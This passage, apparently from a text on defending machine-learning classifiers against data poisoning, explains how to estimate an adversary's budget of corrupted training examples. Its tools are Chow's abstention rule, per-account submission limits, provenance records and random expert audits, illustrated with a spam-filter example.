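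A user who won't name a probability still makes a judgment by acting on the label or ignoring it. Under Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 0.2, acting on a label makes sense if it is wrong with probability at most 20 percent. If the user allows a 5 percent chance that the hypothesis class is wrong, they can rely on the label as long as the chance of more than b corrupted examples is at most 15 percent. Users who put that chance at 1 percent or at 10 percent would therefore all act on the label.

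The estimate is also easier to defend if it is about what adversaries can access rather than what they intend. Suppose 20,000 accounts supplied the spam company's training emails, and each could submit at most five. If the company is 99 percent sure that adversaries control at most ten accounts, it can be 99 percent sure that they supplied at most 50 emails, however they used the accounts. The limit per account is useful only if opening new accounts is difficult.

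Records of where the data came from can support such estimates. Signed records can show who submitted each example and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that its label was true when it arrived. Cryptographic proofs of honest training can stop a trainer from tampering with the procedure, provided that someone else supplies or checks the random numbers, but Alam and Saalmann stress that the proofs don't stop anyone from supplying false data. They still matter here because a budget reported by a dishonest trainer provides no guarantee.

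A random audit gives evidence about the labels themselves. Suppose trusted experts check 6,000 of the 100,000 training emails, chosen at random after the data set is complete. If more than 50 of the 100,000 emails had false labels, the chance of finding none would be below 5 percent. The adversary can't raise that chance, because the company selects the emails at random. Checking 300 emails would be enough to rule out more than 1,000 false labels with the same certainty, but few certificates would hold with that many false labels.

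For a certificate of correctness, the audit needs to count only false labels, because the true rule contradicts no other labels. A certificate of stability also requires a limit on how many correctly labelled examples were added, and such an audit would miss those examples.

An audit shows that the hypothesis class is wrong if no rule in the class fits the labels that the experts confirmed. If some rule does fit, the class may still be wrong, because a rule outside it may fit the same labels, as the range from 10.5 to 20.5 does in the twenty-point example.
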